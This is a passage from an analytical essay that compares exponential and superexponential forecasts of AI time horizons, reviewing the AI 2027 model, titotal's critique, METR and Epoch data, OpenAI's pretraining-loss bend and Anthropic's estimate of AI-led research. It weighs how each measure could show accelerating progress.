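The AI 2027 curve also solves the power law dH/dt = kH^p, with p = 1.15. For the speed of Yudkowsky's uploads, p is 2, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An exponential has p = 1, so the AI 2027 curve is much closer to an exponential. The table compares the two, starting from a horizon of one hour and counting 2,000 hours as a year's work.

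| Time horizon | Months, every doubling 4 months | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Length of the next doubling on the second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 4 months |
| 32 hours | 20 | 16.4 | 2.4 months |
| 1,024 hours (half a year's work) | 40 | 26.1 | 1.4 months |
| 1 million hours (about 500 years' work) | 80 | 35.1 | 15 days |
| 1 billion hours | 120 | 38.3 | 5 days |

The date when the horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last. If each were only 5 percent shorter, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months instead of 40. But it would reach 1,024 hours, about half a year's work, after 32 months, only six months later than on the original curve. The exact percentage therefore matters much less to a forecast based on a half-year horizon than to a forecast of infinity.

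Lifland and Jurkovic had three main reasons for including this curve. First, horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before. Second, each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, but going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be harder. Third, an AI that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

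### titotal's critique

The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the model in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing in part that these reasons do not lead to this particular curve. Doublings might eventually get faster even if they had not started to by 2025, and the argument about skills does not imply that each doubling takes a constant fraction less time than the one before.

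titotal also pointed out that under the superexponential curve the starting horizon hardly matters. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten years' work. An AI that starts at one hour gets there after 31 months. An AI that starts at one second, 3,600 times lower, gets there after 37 months. On the exponential curve, the same handicap delays arrival by almost four years, from 57 months to 104.

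This happens because the model sets the first doubling at four months whatever the starting horizon is. If we kept the feedback law fixed instead, an AI with a one-second horizon would take about 14 months to complete its first doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 139 months. Forecasters measure today's doubling time directly, so they don't need to infer it from today's horizon. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and that rate is mostly a matter of judgement.

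The choice of curve also moves the date a lot. In the example, it brings the superhuman coder forward from 57 months to 31. In his reply, Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections, and the authors revised the model. But he defended the superexponential option and said AI 2027's dates also drew on other evidence and the authors' judgement.

His case for an infinite horizon seems sound, within limits. A horizon can become infinite without anything physical becoming infinite, as with Ord's measure of the time between mistakes. The AI's success rate only has to stay at or above one half however long the task is. But METR's definition stops working before the horizon becomes infinite, because no human expert can be timed on a task that takes 500 years. The curve passes 80,000 hours, about the length of a 40-year career, after 33 months. For the last seven months before it becomes infinite,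 the horizon has no clear meaning for a single worker.

The argument shows that an exponential must fail if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length. But a forecast of the next few years depends on when the curve starts to depart from an exponential, which the argument doesn't establish.

### A feedback loop in place of a trend

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that includes more of the mechanism behind AI progress. It uses the computing power and the human and AI labour that go into research to calculate how fast software improves, and the time horizon grows with that progress. AI that speeds up research therefore speeds up its own improvement, as in the economists' models. The new model keeps a superexponential option but changes its form, so that each doubling of the horizon can require less progress than the last, regardless of how much calendar time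 it takes.

The newer model's median date for the full automation of coding was several years later than the first model's, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They had not ruled out an explosion.

METR's *Notes*, a list of research updates, includes a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa that simplifies the AI Futures model. It has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures model, the agreement between the two is limited evidence for their forecasts.

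### Have time horizons accelerated?

The first model's superexponential curve predicted progress too early. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as giving an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Even at 50 percent, a much easier standard, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only about five hours. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered her guess much too conservative.

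In its original paper, METR fitted several curves to data on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is evidence against a curve in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. It is weaker evidence against a curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, because the two curves in the table above differ by only 3 percent after six months and by about 30 percent after a year. Both differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the horizon of any recent model.

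Doubling times since then have been shorter, which looks like acceleration, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old task set and is 89 days on the new one. Under AI 2027's rule, it would take two successive doublings to shorten the doubling time that much. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

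The uncertainty about the latest models matters more. In the year to February 2026, the horizon grew from 1 hour to about 12, doubling every 97 days on average. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time anywhere from 57 to 144 days, so growth could be much faster than the trend since 2023 or slightly slower.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 test how METR converts human time into difficulty. In one, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

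Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to the straight line elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

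Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 6 minutes to an hour, and most of that rise was in the easy stretch of the scale. The twelvefold rise over the following year was outside that stretch. If Fithian is right, the horizon overstates progress in 2024 but not in 2025, so correcting the scale makes the recent acceleration stronger.

Epoch AI tested four other measures of capability for a break in the trend. Three showed an acceleration around the time that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared. Several things changed in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside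 tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. We would expect this pattern if a new training method had sped up progress on the tasks it suits, even without self-improvement.

### Benchmarks and real work

Good results on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratio is 33. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

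The ratios alone are not evidence against a blow-up, because a curve 33 times lower can have the same shape. The slow growth is better evidence, but it covers only a few months, and the 80 percent standard is easily distorted on real work. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no AI could have an 80 percent horizon, however capable. Employees may also bring harder problems to better models, which would hide some of the progress.

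### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposed that AI developers use this loss as a common measure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, and the loss measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code.

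Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability p to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all tokens. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half and 1.39 when p is one quarter, so a lower loss is better.

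Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The lines fitted best with the bend at February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times.

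Two straight lines cannot blow up, but a straight line in the loss may still mean accelerating progress underneath. According to the usual scaling law,

L = L0 + a/E^α.

L is the loss, L0 is the lowest loss any model could reach, and E is effective computing, the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency. The constants a and α are positive. If E grows exponentially, the fall in L should slow as L approaches L0. If L instead falls in a straight line that would reach L0 at date C, then E is proportional to 1/(C − t)^(1/α), which is hyperbolic.

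The straight line must bend before it reaches L0, just as the uploads' time for a year's work cannot fall to zero. The record is still striking, because even a steady fall would have required effective computing to accelerate. Using it to predict a blow-up date would require knowing L0, and small errors in L0 would shift the date greatly.

The bend may have a simpler explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. gw does not claim certainty but calls this the null hypothesis to beat.

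The earlier part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Ord's worry that the bend in the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI has said that its sample of unseen code is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the bend.

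Data from a second company also favour a partial catch-up. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels.

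If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at least as fast. The nine months of data since the bend are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same bend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, stayed on trend in early 2026, and so did METR's own index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so capability can rise while the loss stays flat. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Reinforcement learning, which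 comes after pretraining, produced much of the difference.

OpenAI's progress looks slow until 2026 and then fast if we measure loss, but much steadier if we measure benchmark scores. A blow-up curve fitted to only one of these records would mostly reflect OpenAI's decisions about which stage of training to improve.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Loss and time horizons measure what AI research produces. Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of that research AI does. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

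This is the closest of the recent measures to the feedback loop, but two measurements cannot show what kind of curve it follows. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must level off even if progress explodes. It also does not measure the speed of research. If the 26 percent had taken no human time, research would have been at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That limit assumes AI does not help with the work people lead, which is almost certainly false. By July, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and in another of METR's notes Kwa argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

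METR used Anthropic's data to assess the speed of progress more directly. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, its in-house capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. More computing power or a better training method could also have contributed.

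dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew other trend lines through the same points. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination. Under either reading, progress is faster than it was, and neither shows whether it will keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

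### When would the curves separate?

The table starts from a time horizon that has recently been doubling every 89 days and shows how many times longer it would become under four assumptions about its later growth. In the third row, the growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, as in the bank example, where the balance grows ever faster but never becomes infinite. In the last two rows, the second doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the first.

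| What happens next | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 2 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up ends, and doublings take 196 days again | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | Never |
| Doublings keep taking 89 days | 17-fold | 290-fold | Never |
| The growth rate rises by a constant amount per doubling | 29-fold | 5,200-fold | Never |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | 32-fold | 80,000-fold | 29 months |

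After one year, the last two rows differ by about 10 percent, which is too little for any present measure to detect. By the time they differ clearly, an AI that started with a 16-hour horizon would have a horizon of decades of human work. Testing it would require tasks of that length, and METR already struggles with much shorter ones. Its January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

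A return to the old pace would be much easier to detect. After a year, the horizon would be about a fifth of what a steady 89-day doubling time gives and about a ninth of what either accelerating curve gives. Tasks of a few hundred hours would be enough to show a difference that large, even if the human completion times were wrong by a factor of two.
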